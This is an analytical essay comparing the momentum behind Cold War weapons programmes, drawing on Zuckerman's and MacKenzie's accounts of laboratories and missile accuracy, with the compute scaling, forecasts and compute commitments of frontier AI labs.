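# Technological momentum in weapons development and the scaling of frontier AI

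## Zuckerman's claim that weapons laboratories drive the arms race

Governments often keep paying for better weapons when the ones they own are already adequate, or before anyone has decided what the weapons are for. The nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union is the standard example. Some historians and former officials explain it by each side's military needs, others by each side's fear of the other. A third explanation is that the organisations that design the weapons drive the race, because thousands of people there have careers and skills that depend on the next design. This explanation suggests a comparison with the companies that now train ever larger AI models.

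In his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, said that the forces on alert carried more than 2,200 nuclear weapons, and that 400 of these, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. He justified at least some of the excess on the grounds that planners had to assume a surprise attack would destroy part of the force first. But in a later passage, which the nuclear-policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2014) reproduces, he also spoke of a "mad momentum" in the development of all new nuclear weapons. If a system works well, he warned, pressure comes "from many directions" to buy far more of it than prudence requires.

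Weapons laboratories are compared here with frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Frontier labs improve their models largely by scaling, which means using more data, larger models and more compute (the amount of computation used to train or run a model). Whether they keep scaling for the same reasons that weapons laboratories kept developing weapons depends on what those reasons were, and people who saw the arms race up close disagreed about that.

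### The man in the laboratory

Solly Zuckerman thought that most of the pressure behind the arms race came from weapons laboratories. Zuckerman (1904–1993) was a South African-born zoologist who studied the effects of bombing for the Allies in the Second World War. According to GBH's *Interview with Solly Zuckerman, 1987* (1987), recorded for an American television history of the nuclear age, he was chief scientific adviser to the British Ministry of Defence from 1960 to 1966 and to the government from 1964 to 1971. At the ministry he closely studied war games in which both sides used nuclear shells and bombs in Europe. Each side answered a weapon with a bigger one until the region was useless to everybody. He told GBH that he knew of no such game that anyone could win.

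Zuckerman thought that mutual deterrence already existed by the early 1960s, so further refinement of the weapons had no military purpose. He argued that the weapons laboratories, rather than military need, were driving the arms race, in a 1980 lecture, *Science Advisers, Scientific Advisers and Nuclear Weapons*, and in the book *Nuclear Illusion and Reality* (1982).

In Zuckerman's account, the process starts with a designer who sees how to improve an old warhead or make a new one. In a passage that the London Review of Books quotes, "the man in the laboratory" proposes the change "for this or that arcane reason". Zuckerman puts "the technician, not the commander in the field" at the heart of the arms race. A new warhead then needs a new missile, and the missile needs a new system to fit into, so one proposal grows into a programme.

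Zuckerman held that the technician starts the process of formulating a military need for a weapon, and that inflated accounts of Soviet strength then make the need look urgent. He cited George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's science adviser, who said that twenty years of predictions about the Soviet threat had always been far-fetched. He also cited Herbert York, the Pentagon's first director of defence research, who complained of "phoney intelligence" that better-informed officials could not rebut because the real figures were secret. York added that some promoters of the arms race had "made up problems to fit the solution" on which they had spent their lives. This is good evidence of exaggeration, but York blamed people "at all levels of government", which is a wider charge than Zuckerman's.

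The commanders pass the proposal upwards. By convention they advise on national security, but in Zuckerman's account they mostly pass on what the laboratories want. In *Britain and the bomb*, a set of extracts from the book, Zuckerman (1981) repeated a remark he had first made twenty years before, that "no military genius or experience" had gone into the intercontinental missile, and that if someone wrote the name of a city on each one, the firms that made the missiles might as well operate them. Ministers finally receive a secret technical case that they cannot check, and they adopt it. Zuckerman's remedy was that politicians "will have to take charge of the technical men".

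The people in this chain don't have to be fools or warmongers. A reviewer in The Spectator (1982) thought the most valuable part of the book was its point that every step looks "eminently sane" to the person who takes it.

### Livermore, Teller and the Strategic Defense Initiative

Throughout the 1980s Zuckerman returned to the example of the Strategic Defense Initiative, or Star Wars, a research programme for a shield against ballistic missiles, much of it in space, which grew out of an announcement by President Reagan in March 1983. In a 1986 essay for The New York Review of Books, Zuckerman dated the programme's real beginning to 1972, when the superpowers signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty limited each of them to two defensive sites, later one, and prohibited the development of defences in space. Scientists working on lasers and particle beams continued anyway, encouraged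 by military chiefs who had doubted the wisdom of the treaty. Few of the scientists needed much urging, because "it was their jobs that were on the line".

Some of this work took place at Livermore, a Californian laboratory that opened in 1952 as a competitor to Los Alamos after the physicist Edward Teller campaigned for it. By the mid-1980s it had about 8,000 employees and cost the government more than $800 million a year. About a dozen young scientists there were designing an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. In theory, metal rods around a bomb would turn part of its radiation into narrow beams in the instant before the blast destroyed the device. Each beam would explode a paper-thin layer of a rising missile's skin, and the shock would wreck the missile. Zuckerman, following William Broad's book *Star Warriors*, believed that Teller's picture of such weapons did much to give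 Reagan the idea of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". According to an account held by the Reagan Library (2025), George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser and a former Los Alamos man, soon gave his support too, declaring that progress in computers and lasers offered the possibility of a workable missile defence.

So a device came before the strategy, as Zuckerman's scheme requires, but other details fit the scheme badly. By Zuckerman's own account, Keyworth and the White House Science Council learned of the speech only five days before Reagan gave it, so the proposal did not come up through the official scientific advisers. Teller admitted to Broad that perhaps a majority of American scientists opposed the programme. He also thought that the permanently orbiting battle stations favoured by other supporters of the shield were too easy to attack, and he preferred to launch his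 lasers from submarines at the last moment. Zuckerman knew only at second hand what passed between Teller and Reagan, though his example depends on it. And if Reagan preferred one physicist's hopes to the doubts of most of the others, he was choosing which technical men to listen to and was not at their mercy.

The programme did attract supporters once it had funding. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an official panel on the shield's software because he thought the job impossible, wrote that almost everyone he knew in the military-industrial world saw a new "pot of gold". In that part of the programme's history, the political decision preceded the experts' commitment.

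### Momentum and determinism

Zuckerman described after 1972 what the American historian Thomas Hughes called technological momentum, the tendency of a technical programme to continue in its direction because of the people, money, skills and organisations committed to it. Hughes's 1969 article on the German chemical industry followed engineers who had learned to make ammonia at high pressure. When the First World War ended, they had plant, skills and a large organisation, and they looked for other uses for them, first in methanol and then in petrol made from coal. Momentum grows with time, so a technology that is fairly open to deliberate control when young becomes hard to steer as it matures.

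Technological determinism is a much stronger view, which holds that technology develops by its own logic and society adapts to it. Momentum should fade if someone cuts a programme's budget and the team disperses, but if determinism is right, cutting the budget delays the technology by a few years at most, because somebody else will build it.

Zuckerman's argument fits Hughes's idea of technological momentum, because it focuses on particular people in particular laboratories and his remedy assumes that politicians could overrule them. He sometimes sounds like a determinist, as when he wrote in 1980 that scientists and technologists were "determining the future" and that the nuclear world had not come about in response to any outside demand. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, whose *Inventing Accuracy* (1990) is often cited alongside Zuckerman, rejects determinism outright.

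### Strategic need and fear of the other side

Another explanation is that governments bought the weapons they believed they needed. The National Security Archive (2021), introducing a collection of documents on the middle years of the Cold War, concludes that neither superpower wanted to be in an inferior position and that both sought an advantage. If so, no fixed number of weapons ever counted as enough. Zuckerman's puzzle arises only for someone who thinks deterrence is the only use of nuclear weapons. A planner who hoped to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos had a use for more warheads and greater accuracy. Zuckerman considered that hope an illusion, because tens of millions of civilians would die anyway and the submarines would survive to retaliate. He may well have been right, but the governments that bought the weapons held that hope as much as the designers did.

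A case from Zuckerman's own ministry fits his claim poorly. In 1961 the Soviet Union broke a three-year moratorium on nuclear tests, and Britain agreed to resume testing alongside the United States. Moore's archival study, *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found great reluctance in the government and no strong lobbying for tests from either the military or the atomic scientists. Ministers found it convenient to describe the tests as a technical necessity, but they agreed to them for a political reason, to support the Americans. The scientists were also working on ways to detect tests so that a treaty could ban them. Politicians used the laboratory's authority to justify their own decision, which is close to the reverse of what Zuckerman described.

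Another explanation of arms races is action-reaction, in which each side responds to what the other does or might do. McNamara argued for it in the same speech that contains the "mad momentum" remark, saying that even "realistically potential actions" by one side necessarily trigger reactions on the other. The National Institute for Public Policy's *The “Action Reaction” Arms Race Narrative* (2021) objects that people have used the theory since the early 1960s to argue that American restraint would bring restraint elsewhere, and that few of them examine the actual history. This is a fair objection to any claim that reactions are automatic, but it leaves room for a looser version, in which fear of the other side gives existing proposals a chance of approval.

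Teller had wanted to build a hydrogen bomb since the war, but in 1945 the director of Los Alamos told him that his plans were unrealistic. A review of Teller's memoirs in the London Review of Books describes how he cultivated sympathetic generals and congressmen. The first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, changed the politics. In a 1988 essay for The New York Review of Books, Zuckerman recounts that the official committee of scientific advisers, under Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against the new bomb, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured it. President Truman sided with the Chiefs, although Teller still had no working design. Without Teller there might have been no proposal ready in 1949, but it is hard to see one succeeding without the Soviet test.

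Zuckerman partly conceded that the laboratories' own momentum is connected to the rivalry between the two sides. In the extracts from his book, he observes that merely continuing research on missile defence creates suspicion, even if the defences could never work. In that case, a laboratory that continues its work for its own reasons gives the other side something to react to, and then uses the reaction to argue for more work.

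### Two studies of how weapons begin

Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975) traces the origins of one weapon, a set of warheads that ride on a single missile and separate towards different targets. Greenwood found that several groups of engineers reached the idea at about the same time in the early 1960s, helped by work on rockets that could place more than one satellite in orbit. This much fits Zuckerman's account, but the idea prospered because it suited nearly everyone. The Air Force wanted to cover more targets, and the Navy wanted to get warheads past Soviet missile defences. McNamara wanted an answer to generals who were asking for more missiles, and he could offer them more warheads on each existing missile instead. When one justification weakened, others were available. Greenwood concluded that no single cause, whether technical, bureaucratic or strategic, could account for the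 programme.

Matthew Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* (1988) compared weapons innovation in the United States and the Soviet Union, with tactical nuclear weapons as its main case. American innovations tended to start with scientists and the officers who worked with them. They spotted a possibility, built support among colleagues, promoted it in Congress and the services by pointing to an outside threat, and won endorsement from the top only late in the process. In the Soviet Union, secrecy and central control discouraged initiative in the design bureaus, and large programmes tended to start when the leadership decided to respond to a foreign development, often an American one.

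Evangelista's comparison is the best support for Zuckerman's claim and also shows its limits most clearly. The American half closely matches Zuckerman's chain of proposal, justification and adoption, but the Soviet half is nothing like it. Zuckerman blamed the laboratories "of both sides", although he admitted in his book that he did not know how decisions were made in Moscow. If Evangelista is right, laboratory initiative explains a good deal about the American programme, while action-reaction explains more about the Soviet one.

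### The laboratory directors and the test ban

The most direct testimony about a laboratory's power over a president comes from Harold Agnew, who ran Los Alamos from 1970 to 1979. In 1978 President Carter retreated from a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, which would have removed weapons designers' means of proving new warheads, and he did not conclude the treaty. About three years later, Agnew told Mulkin in an interview in *The View from San Diego* that he and Roger Batzel, the director of Livermore, had met Carter for almost two hours. "There's no question in my mind that Roger and I turned Carter around," he said.

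Agnew was boasting a little, and his evidence is thin, because he inferred the directors' success from the number of enemies they made. Kincade, in *Banning nuclear tests*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, gives several causes for the administration's hesitation, including doubts about whether the Senate would ratify a treaty, vigorous lobbying by opponents of limits on the military, and a shift of attention from whether the Soviets would comply to whether the American stockpile would stay reliable. The laboratories were the leading authority on the stockpile's reliability, so the directors' influence overlaps with Kincade's list. Agnew also mentions that the directors got their meeting through James Schlesinger, the energy secretary.

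Presidents could also seek advice from other scientists. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors* (2019) points out that leaders tend to choose advisers who share their politics, and that the President's Science Advisory Committee, which also wanted a test ban, helped Eisenhower and Kennedy stand up to the ban's opponents. Even then, the treaty Kennedy got in 1963 was a compromise that allowed underground tests, and York recalled that winning support in Congress required a promise of a vigorous underground programme. The United States eventually stopped testing in 1992, with both laboratories still open.

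### How much of the claim survives

Agnew said in his interview that the laboratories once had great freedom to move money between projects, which let them start work on new ideas without first asking for a budget. He thought they had credibility in Washington because everyone knew that their staff had nothing personal to gain. This freedom and credibility go a long way toward explaining why American weapons so often began in the laboratories, as Zuckerman claimed. The laboratories could also use these advantages to promote restraints on weapons. Agnew and others pressed Kennedy to fit warheads with electronic locks, so that nobody who seized one could fire it, and the military fought the idea.

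Zuckerman's claim about origins holds up well for the United States, but his claim that ministers and commanders merely ratify what the technicians send them does not hold up. Reagan and Truman each chose between camps of scientists, the services wanted MIRVs for their own reasons, and the British government resumed testing without pressure from its laboratories. Zuckerman was more careful in some places than in his famous sentences. He wrote that senators also answer to military chiefs, industry and voters, and that a British prime minister with a majority could defy the laboratories, as he thought Harold Macmillan had done in 1960 over the test ban.

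In Zuckerman's account, the man in the laboratory looks at a missile and sees a way to improve it, usually with a smaller warhead or a more accurate guidance system. Zuckerman also never asks why those changes counted as improvements, or why the people who paid for them expected the next one to arrive on time.

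## How MacKenzie explains the growth of missile accuracy

Zuckerman's designers take it for granted that a more accurate missile is a better one. In *Inventing Accuracy*, MacKenzie asks where that assumption came from. He argues that accuracy grew because particular laboratories, firms and military offices expected it to grow, committed money and careers to that expectation, and persuaded others to share it. He rejects the two usual explanations, which are technological determinism and the idea that states chose a strategy that called for accurate missiles and then ordered them. He drew on 140 interviews with engineers, officers and senior officials, including McNamara.

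### What accuracy is for

Engineers express a missile's accuracy as its circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads land. An appendix to *Inventing Accuracy* explains the conventional arithmetic for attacking a single small target, such as the underground concrete silo that houses a missile. It needs one other number, the lethal radius, which is the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the target. The chance that one warhead succeeds is then:

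kill probability = 1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / circular error probable)²)

If the two distances are equal, the exponent is 1 and the chance is 50%, since half the warheads land close enough. If the designers halve the error, the ratio becomes 2, the exponent becomes 4, and the chance rises to about 94%. Doubling the lethal radius would have the same effect, but that radius grows only with the cube root of the explosive yield, so they would need a bomb eight times as powerful.

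Against a city, the same improvement makes almost no difference. A large warhead wrecks ordinary buildings several kilometres away, and once the lethal radius is four times the error, the formula already gives a more than 99.99% chance of destroying the target. Better guidance is therefore of little military use to a government that wants only to threaten cities in retaliation, but of great use to one that wants to destroy the other side's missiles and command posts, which strategists call counterforce.

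The other side can respond by reinforcing its silos with concrete. Leitenberg (2026) notes that an American missile of moderate accuracy and yield might well threaten a Soviet silo built to withstand 300 pounds per square inch, but probably not one hardened to 2,000. Better guidance restores the attacker's advantage and gives the defender a reason to fear a first strike and launch early, which is why a change of a few hundred metres in accuracy could matter so much politically.

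### One kind of instrument, two kinds of buyer

American missiles mostly used inertial guidance, which needs no outside signal. Gyroscopes, spinning wheels that resist changes of direction, hold a small platform steady inside the missile. Accelerometers on the platform measure every change in speed, and a computer adds up these changes to calculate the missile's velocity and position. An enemy can't jam the system, but the system's small errors accumulate.

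After the Second World War, some eminent physicists thought the method could not work over long distances. No instrument inside a sealed box can distinguish acceleration from gravity, so one that has to find the vertical will register a change of speed as a tilt. The physicist George Gamow, who advised the Air Force, made this objection in a paper called "Vertical, Vertical, Who's Got the Vertical?" Zimmerman (1992), reviewing MacKenzie's book in *Physics Today*, hints at the solution with an imaginary plumb bob on a string as long as the Earth's radius. The bob stays at the centre of the globe however the vehicle moves, so the string always points straight down. Engineers can make gyroscopes and accelerometers behave like that pendulum.

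Charles Stark Draper, who ran the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), promised a working system before he had one. He called a classified conference on the subject and invited Gamow, who did not attend. The Air Force continued its funding. MacKenzie points out that until people like Draper had made such a device believable, nobody in the armed forces could seriously need it, any more than they could need anti-gravity.

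So far Draper resembles Zuckerman's man in the laboratory, but he had allies whom Zuckerman's scheme leaves out. Radio signals from the ground could also steer the early missiles, and at first they did so more accurately than inertial guidance. But a network of Air Force officers and engineers, whom MacKenzie calls the "guidance mafia", preferred inertial guidance because an enemy could interfere with radio. Some of them were graduates of Draper's courses. They won partly by arguing that accuracy was not very important for the massive strike that the Air Force then planned, although inertial guidance later became famous for its accuracy.

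MacKenzie then compares missiles with aircraft, which used the same kind of instrument. Airlines and air forces wanted navigation systems that were small, cheap, reliable and easy to manufacture, and they accepted an error of roughly a mile for each hour of flight. Manufacturers therefore worked on simpler gyroscopes, including one that replaced the spinning wheel with laser beams. Draper's laboratory and the Air Force's missile office pursued extreme accuracy instead, through three generations of the Minuteman missile and on to the MX of the 1980s. Northrop, the contractor, had serious trouble producing the MX's guidance unit, an intricate sphere nicknamed the "beryllium baby".

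This comparison is strong evidence against determinism. The physics of a gyroscope is the same in an airliner and a missile, so if better gyroscopes naturally meant more accurate ones, both industries should have developed them in the same direction. The comparison is much weaker evidence against the view that governments buy what they need, because a warhead aimed at a silo has to arrive within a hundred metres of its target by inertial navigation alone, and an airliner doesn't.

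### The Navy changes its missile

The Navy's missiles are harder to reconcile with the view that strategy came first. Polaris, which went to sea in 1960, was accurate enough to hit cities but little else. Because its submarines could hide, it did not have to be fired quickly or first. The Navy's Special Projects Office, which ran the programme, cared most about reliability and finishing on time. Naval officers came to argue that a limited force that could survive an attack and then destroy cities was enough to deter the Soviet Union. This argument fitted the missile they were getting and distinguished the Navy from the Air Force, which wanted counterforce.

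Thirty years later the Navy deployed the Trident D5, which rivalled the MX in its ability to destroy silos. *Why the US Navy went for Hard-Target Counterforce in Trident II* (Spinardi, 1990) treats the new missile as a major shift in the Navy's nuclear role. The technical obstacle had been that a submarine's position is never known perfectly, and any error in it at launch carries through to the target. One remedy was for the missile to sight a star during flight and correct its course. The firm Kearfott promoted this method, and a group of Navy planners who wanted counterforce supported it.

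The Special Projects Office resisted star sighting for years because it added complexity, threatened reliability and cut across the boundary between the branches responsible for guidance and navigation. It also risked turning the missile into a different kind of weapon. The Navy cancelled a star-sighting system intended for Poseidon, the successor to Polaris, and adopted one only on the next missile, the Trident C4. Even then, it did so mainly for range. A missile that flies further lets a submarine hide in more of the ocean, and the star sight made up for the accuracy lost over a longer flight. Once the equipment was in place, aiming at silos was a much smaller step. James Schlesinger, defence secretary in the mid-1970s, also wanted options for limited nuclear strikes, and pressure from his department helped the advocates of accuracy.

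In *Response 9*, a short commentary on the book, Downes picks out an exchange about star sighting in which one expert reasoned, "I could provide it, so I should provide it", and his superior disagreed. The expert's reasoning fits Zuckerman's account of weapons scientists. But according to Draper's *Navy Strategic Systems*, the laboratory's engineers have designed the inertial guidance for every submarine-launched ballistic missile the Navy has deployed. They therefore worked on both the missile designed to hit cities and the one designed to hit silos, so their enthusiasm alone can't explain the change from one to the other.

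Defenders of the strategic explanation can still reply that American policy moved towards counterforce in the 1970s and that the Navy belatedly followed. I find no reason in MacKenzie's evidence to doubt that Schlesinger played an important part.

But he exerted his influence through pressure and money, and the designs he favoured already had sponsors and opponents inside the Navy. Spinardi (1994), who also interviewed many of the participants, concluded in his history of the programme that the technology was neither completely out of control nor very much under control.

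### Other countries, and the trouble with measuring

France and China had no comparable race for accuracy. Their forces were too small to disarm a superpower, so they aimed at cities. This fits the strategic explanation just as well as it fits MacKenzie's case against determinism.

The Soviet Union is the more useful comparison, because it had the forces and the money for counterforce. Soviet and American engineers both started from the German V-2 rocket but ended up with different designs. Soviet designers supported their gyroscopes on pressurised gas, while Draper floated his in liquid. They also worked around the limits of their onboard computers. Zimmerman thought it was hard to say whose solutions were better. He also called the Soviet chapter "necessarily far less detailed" than the rest, because MacKenzie had to rely on Western intelligence, technical publications and interviews with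 American analysts.

Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, used Soviet records that became available later, the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a Communist Party adviser on the defence industry. American intelligence had estimated that the improved missiles the Soviet Union began testing in 1977 had a circular error probable of 220 to 280 metres. Soviet planners used their own flight tests to estimate it at 350 to 400 metres. If a warhead can destroy a silo from 300 metres away, the formula gives it a 63% chance of doing so with an error of 250 metres, but only 32% with an error of 400.

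Podvig concludes that accuracy was not a high Soviet priority. Engineers were developing a warhead that could steer itself towards the target, but the missiles deployed in the late 1970s and early 1980s did not carry it. The Soviet Union put more effort into missiles that could survive an attack. Soviet missiles still became more accurate. The error of the heaviest one fell from 700 metres in the 1974 version to 370 in 1979 and 220 in 1988, and Podvig himself describes better accuracy as a main goal of the 1977 upgrade. A determinist could fairly say that the Soviet Union followed the American trend with a delay. MacKenzie's comparison shows that the two superpowers differed in their designs and pace, but it is weaker evidence that they could have gone in different directions.

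Podvig's archival research also complicates Evangelista's account, in which Soviet programmes started at the top. The leadership approved three multiple-warhead missiles largely to satisfy the design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. Podvig attributes the build-up mainly to the inertia of the military-industrial complex and the lack of any mechanism to contain it, which is technological momentum in Hughes's sense.

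The disagreement over Soviet accuracy illustrates the chapter of MacKenzie's book that Zimmerman considered most controversial. Nobody has fought a nuclear missile war, so every accuracy figure is inferred from tests. Crews prepare a few test missiles with great care and launch them without hurry, whereas in a war they would fire hundreds in haste. The Soviet tests covered about 6,300 kilometres, but the American silos were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres away, and Podvig had no data to correct for the difference. MacKenzie found that the people who produced such figures knew the weaknesses in them. Officials who relied on the figures were more confident, and critics of the programmes were the most sceptical.

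Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, objects that this leads to relativism, because if technical facts depend on who believes them, MacKenzie's own claims have no better foundation. But MacKenzie thinks that people establish accuracy through instruments, models and assumptions that others can dispute, not that accuracy is a fiction, so the objection is less serious. The Kataev papers show that such disputes can end with one side's figure looking much worse than the other's.

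### A trajectory as a self-fulfilling prophecy

In a 1992 essay, later collected in *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie developed a general theory from this history. Economists such as Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter had written of "natural trajectories", persistent patterns of technical change such as the mechanisation of manual work. MacKenzie worried that the metaphor might lead readers to think technology moves like a thrown stone, with people choosing only the initial direction and physical forces doing the rest. He agreed that a persistent pattern has momentum, but "never momentum of its own". It persists partly because engineers and others believe that it will.

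His clearest example comes from supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed that speed would rise tenfold every five years. The designer of one supercomputer, the ETA10, told MacKenzie that he had used such a figure when he decided that the new machine must be ten times as fast as its predecessor, the Cyber 205. A microchip expert told him that better chips would probably make it about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by making several processors work in parallel. The expected rate of progress thus determined a basic feature of the design, and a machine built to that design would help to confirm the expectation.

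The prophecy also held designers back. Trying to build the fastest computer possible would have meant more risk of failure and a higher price, and few supercomputers cost more than $20 million. Designers, managers and financiers used the expected rate of progress to judge how much ambition was reasonable. Simple accounts of technological races tend to explain why everyone hurries but not why they all move at about the same speed.

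Everybody in that industry wanted faster machines, but missile accuracy had opponents, who feared that it would make a first strike attractive. The prophecy worked differently here because many of them assumed that accuracy would improve whatever they did and that no arms control agreement could stop it. So they didn't fight it, and their silence made the improvement easier. Officials also helped by making a change of strategy sound like maintenance when they described new missiles as "modernisation".

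MacKenzie calls a trajectory an institution, meaning that it survives because people have acquired interests in its continuing and have built their plans and routines around the expectation that it will. Money is another such institution. People accept banknotes because they expect others to accept them, and this expectation is reasonable as long as it is widely shared.

MacKenzie does not claim that belief is enough. Many confident predictions about technology fail, and physical constraints help determine which patterns people can sustain. The designer of the ETA10 could not have obtained his fourfold gain from the chips by persuading everyone to expect it. This concession is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because one can attribute successes to belief and failures to physical limits. The strongest evidence would come from trends that stopped for lack of sponsors when further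 progress was still physically possible. MacKenzie has some evidence of this sort. Honeywell's electrostatic gyroscope performed better than its rivals but was hard to sell for use in submarines, because the gain did not justify the cost and trouble of fitting it. He also thought that the MX's guidance sphere might be the last of its line. The book's epilogue extends the argument to nuclear weapons, which he thought people could in some sense uninvent.

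### Weapons laboratories as customers

The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore bought supercomputers to simulate nuclear explosions, and MacKenzie studied how their purchases influenced the machines' design. Martin's review of *Knowing Machines* reports his finding that the laboratories certainly encouraged the emphasis on fast floating-point arithmetic, which physical simulations need to handle very large and very small numbers, but that their influence was otherwise hard to see.

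That is a modest result for two such powerful customers, but it concerns the quantity that the industry had promised to multiply by ten. A supercomputer could be fast at many things, and the laboratories helped decide which kind of speed counted. Martin complains that MacKenzie misses the main point, since the use of computers for war matters far more than the influence of war on computers. He may be right about which subject is more important, but the customer's choice of measure still matters a good deal for explaining a technology's trajectory, because designers can only aim at progress that somebody has agreed to measure.

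## What keeps AI scaling going

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and researchers settled early on using its prediction error to measure progress. Since 2020 the frontier labs have had a formula that relates this error to compute, and they have kept increasing compute severalfold each year. Three mechanisms from the history of weapons might explain this growth. The labs expect growth and plan around it, they have signed contracts that are hard to leave, and they may help to define the national need that their models serve. A simpler explanation is that larger models work better and people pay for them.

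### How the labs came to expect growth

In *AI's Scale*, an essay for the London Review of Books, MacKenzie (2026) traces the drive for scale to how supporters of neural networks came to interpret the field's history. For decades these networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, did slightly worse than other methods. Their supporters later decided that the idea had been sound but the networks had been too small. The turning point came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a network called AlexNet in an annual image-recognition contest. It ran on two Nvidia graphics chips in Krizhevsky's bedroom, and its error rate was 40% lower than that of the best conventional rival. Until about 2014, a typical research project used at most eight such chips. Then technology companies got involved, and the compute behind the leading models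 began to grow four- or fivefold a year.

MacKenzie writes in an essay that AlexNet launched AI on a "trajectory of ever-increasing scale". The word "trajectory" recalls his earlier work, but the essay doesn't mention missiles or self-fulfilling prophecies, so the comparison with missile guidance is not his.

His best evidence for the power of expectation comes from OpenAI. Sam Altman recalls that when he, Sutskever and others founded it in 2015, they had a "religious" level of belief that neural networks would keep improving with scale. If he remembers correctly, they held this belief about four years before anyone at the company published a measurement to support it. But Altman said this after scaling had worked, and interviewers rarely seek out founders who believed just as firmly in something that failed.

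### The scaling law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied the measurement. Working mostly at OpenAI, they trained models with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. When the model's size suited the compute available and data was plentiful, the error followed a simple rule:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

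Using ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Using a hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%. Halving the error would require 2^20 times the compute, roughly a millionfold increase, which would take ten years at fourfold growth a year. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending at the upper end, but they warned that it must flatten before the error reaches zero.

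Researchers have since revised the rule. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, gives the version now in common use, which adds a floor:

error ≈ floor + constant × compute^(−κ)

Here κ is a small positive number, and extra compute reduces only the part of the error above the floor.

The original advice on how to spend the compute has also changed. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that model size should grow much faster than the amount of data, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this conclusion with encouraging very large models such as GPT-3. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. So for about two years, a published regularity had encouraged companies to build models too big for their data. This supports MacKenzie's kind of explanation better than Altman's memory does, because an expectation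 determined the design of a machine, much as one did for the ETA10 supercomputer. But the expectation did not determine the errors the models made, and researchers eventually exposed the mistake by measuring them.

Labs now also use compute to train models further after the first stage and to let finished models work longer on a question. Lu thinks similar regularities may hold for these uses, although researchers have not agreed on a formula. The expectation that more compute will help therefore no longer depends on the equation that first justified it.

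### From a growth rate to a plan

Suppose a lab expects compute at the frontier to grow fourfold a year. A model due in two years then needs sixteen times as much compute as today's. The lab can use better chips, more chips or longer training runs, and the gains from each multiply together.

Figures in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) show roughly how OpenAI managed it. The power capacity of the data centres it rents rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, a factor of 9.5. Newer chips also did about 1.8 times as much computation for the same power. Together, these changes raised OpenAI's computing capacity from the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 1.7 million, a seventeenfold increase. Without the better chips, it would have needed nearly twice the power, or nearly twice as long for each training run. These figures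 cover all of OpenAI's computing, including answering customers, but Epoch AI notes that they roughly match the trend in training runs.

OpenAI also has targets and plans around a growth rate, but it isn't simply extrapolating its past growth. Its internal forecast puts capacity in the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. If the forecast means 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027, capacity will grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with threefold before.

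In 1996 Gordon Moore, the co-founder of Intel, described how a rate of progress can sustain itself. His "law" held that the number of components on a chip would double at regular intervals. Once such a trend is established, he said, it becomes "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company recognises that it will fall behind if it doesn't keep pace. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, applies the remark to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may make AGI arrive sooner.

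The RAND report does not measure this effect and has trouble avoiding it. It rates capital investment as one of the most robust signals of where AI is heading, because investment reflects what the industry believes. But it also argues that forecasts help raise that capital, so a forecaster who relies on investment figures is partly relying on other forecasts.

Chipmakers could also schedule their work around shared dates, because their trade association published roadmaps based on Moore's law. Lu points out that AI has no single agreed pace. Rivalry may partly substitute for a shared schedule. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) cite the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that superintelligent machines would give their owners such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to build them first. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI does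 become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believe that it is. They base this conclusion on what people have written about AI's future and do not examine how any lab set its budget. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also argues that many scenarios of AI catastrophe ignore how people respond to predictions, and it cites MacKenzie's work on economic models that help to create the markets they describe.

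### Contracts that require growth

A lab that expects to grow has to reserve chips and electricity years ahead. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that his company must do this before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring. Anthropic loses customers to competitors if it reserves too little and may be unable to pay if it reserves too much. He said Anthropic plans around a pessimistic case, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts.

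Even so, Anthropic's filings for its autumn 2026 stock-market listing list purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, of $900.9 billion in the November 10 version and $895.4 billion in an earlier one. Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026, more than twice the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. About half of the total is due before the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045.

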